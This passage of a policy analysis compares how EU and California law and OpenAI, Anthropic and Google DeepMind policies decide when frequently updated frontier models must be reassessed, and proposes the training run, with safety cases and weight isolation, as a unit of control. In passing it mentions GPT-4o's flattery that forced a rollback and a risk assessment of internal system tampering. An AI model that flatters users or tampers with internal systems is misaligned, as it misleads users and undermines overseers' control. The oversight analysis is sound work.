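Because the model never counts as a new one, the provider's duties never restart. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and assess risks continuously, with more thorough assessments "at regular intervals and before key decisions". The guidelines don't specify the length of the intervals. Under the Act, the provider should also maintain adequate cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle. A developer who air-gapped only post-training would therefore still have to protect the base model adequately from the start of pretraining, though this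 may not require an air gap.

The rule is different when another company changes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if the company's own training uses an amount of compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". The company's duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model was in the Act's top risk class, in which case the company also takes on the full risk duties.

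Cursor's Composer 2 would easily pass this test. If the base model took a quarter of the total computing power and Cursor's training took the rest, Cursor used three times as much as the original training, or nine times the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today.

If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original model took, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model in the top risk class, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the fixed threshold is one-fiftieth of the usual one, which makes the test much stricter.

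Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original computing power quickly and materially changed what a model could do. A security rule that exempted small training runs would miss such cases.

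### Substantial modification in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, ties its main reporting duty to model releases. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the count as cumulative.

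A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The law requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report, but it doesn't define the term. Developers can therefore revise the test as training changes, but a company that updates its model every day has an obvious reason to count only large changes.

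It is also unclear whose changes count. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, discusses modifications by someone other than the original developer. The law covers developers who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. A small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model would apparently have no duty to report, and the original developer may not know about the change.

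Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created another covered model, according to the California Assembly's legislative analysis, *SB 1047*. That is 30 percent of the bill's threshold for an original model, close to the Commission's one third. From January 2027, a state body would have set the computing threshold and could have changed it as models grew.

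SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's employees use doesn't need a transparency report, however often it changes. Large developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Their frameworks must also describe how they secure unreleased weights, though developers can decide which protections to use.

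### When companies test again

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets both laws. For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI says it will update its safety report if it has reason to think its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because a model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training". OpenAI doesn't give a numerical threshold for a material change or a separate test for California's "substantially modified".

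OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed since the last update", if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

The last exception could apply often. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart. If a check falls at a random point in a cycle of that length, the next release has a 40 percent chance of being less than 30 days away. The new model would get its own report, but customers may keep using the old model for months.

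Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. These could catch a change that needs a full assessment, but OpenAI doesn't commit to running them for every update. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He regards the policy as a plan more than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

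These reports can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment. It covers two successors to Claude Mythos 5, Model 1 and Model 2, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of Model 2, the more capable of the two. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered Model 2, even though it was probably a more attractive target for theft than the models on sale.

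Google DeepMind has used fixed capability levels. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. It doesn't matter whether the model got there in one large step or many small ones. But the company can only find out that a model has reached a threshold by testing it, so it still needs a rule for when to test.

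METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they typically called for tests during training and both before and after deployment. Testing during training matters most for an isolation rule, because a model can become worth stealing weeks before it is ready for release.

### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". OpenAI would require the argument much earlier,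 while the weights are still changing.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. The proposed procedure is nevertheless quite specific, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

1. The training team writes a case covering the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of the run.
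2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

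OpenAI had already used the training run as its unit. In August it kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold while it did smaller-scale training to check the model's behavior and its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

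A rule based on runs needs a definition of a run. Suppose a developer divides a 100-day run into ten runs of ten days, each starting from the previous one's last checkpoint. The final weights could be the same, but each run might be small enough to escape a rule for large runs. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the total training since the last approved checkpoint.

That requires a record of which checkpoint came from which. OpenAI has proposed something similar, that developers should be able to find every downstream use of a misaligned model, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A security team could also use such a record to see which later models a thief could improve on with a stolen checkpoint.

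In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would like more people, including the board and technical staff, to have a veto. He also wants a model's attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it.

Anthropic delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against weight theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This shows that a developer can make security a condition for starting a run, but Anthropic did so for pretraining, which partial isolation would leave outside the air gap.

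### How small updates add up

A model updated every five hours gets 1,752 updates a year (8,760 hours ÷ 5). If each update raises its score on a test of hacking skill by 0.02 percentage points, the score rises by about 35 points in a year. But if the developer does a full assessment only when a single update raises the score by at least 2 points, none of these updates would trigger one.

Testing every update wouldn't help if the developer compared each version only with the previous one. If both versions get about half the questions right on a 1,000-question test, the typical error in the difference between their scores is about 2.2 percentage points, more than a hundred times the change the developer is looking for.

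The solution is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. If the developer reassesses the model whenever its score is 5 points above that version's, it will do a full assessment every 250 updates, or about every 52 days, which makes seven a year. A weekly test would be enough, rather than one after every update, because the score rises by only about 0.7 points a week.

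Small changes don't always add up like this. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.02 points, the typical change after a year of 1,752 updates would be 0.02 × √1,752, or about 0.8 points. But reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever earns more reward, so its updates often change the model in the same direction. Composer gradually came to ask more clarifying questions in this way.

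Counting total computing power detects a different kind of accumulation. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update adds 10²². The total passes the threshold in California's SB 53 after 1,000 updates, or about 208 days. The law then covers the model, but further updates can't cross the threshold again. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ can also be crossed only once. The Commission expects providers below that threshold to track their total throughout the model's lifecycle and to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

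An early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Measured in raw operations alone, the training compute of the model in the example would take 9,000 updates, or more than five years, to double. The requirement does catch accumulated change, but much too slowly for a model that improves through many small updates.

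The table shows how each of these rules would treat a long series of small updates.

| Rule | What it measures | Would it catch the total change? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, provider's own updates | Risk, assessed continuously | It should, but no set amount of change triggers a test |
| European Commission, another company's changes | Computing power used for "the modification" | Unclear, because the rule doesn't say whether to add up separate changes |
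| SB 53 | Whether a version is "substantially modified" | Only if the developer's own definition does |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Change in capability since the last report update | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Anthropic's policy | Time | Yes, at the next report |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Level of capability | Yes, if tests are frequent enough |
| OpenAI's safety cases | The run | Only if the run has a limit or the case sets one |

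The best protection would combine score comparisons against a fixed baseline with scheduled reviews. Comparing scores catches fast changes, but only in abilities that the developer tests, and OpenAI had no deployment test for the flattery that made it roll back GPT-4o. Scheduled reviews let people look for problems the tests don't cover. Relying on these reviews alone would leave long gaps, since 438 to 876 five-hour updates would fit between Anthropic's reports.

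### Which unit could define an isolated period

The next table compares two hypothetical models, each built on a single base model. One gets a new release every 75 days, and the other learns from live users and changes every five hours.

| Unit | Start and end | Number per year, 75-day releases | Number per year, five-hour updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | From pretraining until the model goes out of use | 1 | 1 |
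| Release | From launch until withdrawal | About 5 | 1,752 if every update counts |
| Run | From loading a checkpoint until training stops | About 5, plus any abandoned runs | 1, with no planned end |
| Checkpoint | One moment in training | Depends on how often the developer saves | At least 1,752 |

The lifecycle is the best guide to which weights need protection, because it includes the base model and every unreleased version. But isolating the whole lifecycle would mean full isolation, from pretraining until the developer stopped using the model, with none of the savings of a partial plan.

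A release is too late to start isolation, because the weights already exist and the developer usually copies them at that point to servers that customers can reach. A checkpoint is a good unit for testing and inventory, but it has no duration, so staff can't schedule a team's time at an isolated site around it.

The remaining option is the run, which has a starting checkpoint, a set of machines and normally an end. A safety case already requires the developer to describe much of this before training continues, so the developer could use the same document to name the site, list the machines that will hold weights and specify which checkpoint may leave. The leaders who can veto an unsafe run could also veto one whose weights are poorly protected.

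For a run with no natural end, the developer would have to set one. A 30-day limit would allow 144 five-hour updates before each new safety case, which means about twelve safety cases a year. The run could also end early if the model's capability score rose too far above its starting point. Either limit would stop a developer from using one approval indefinitely, but the machines would still stay in isolation between runs if the next run started the same day.
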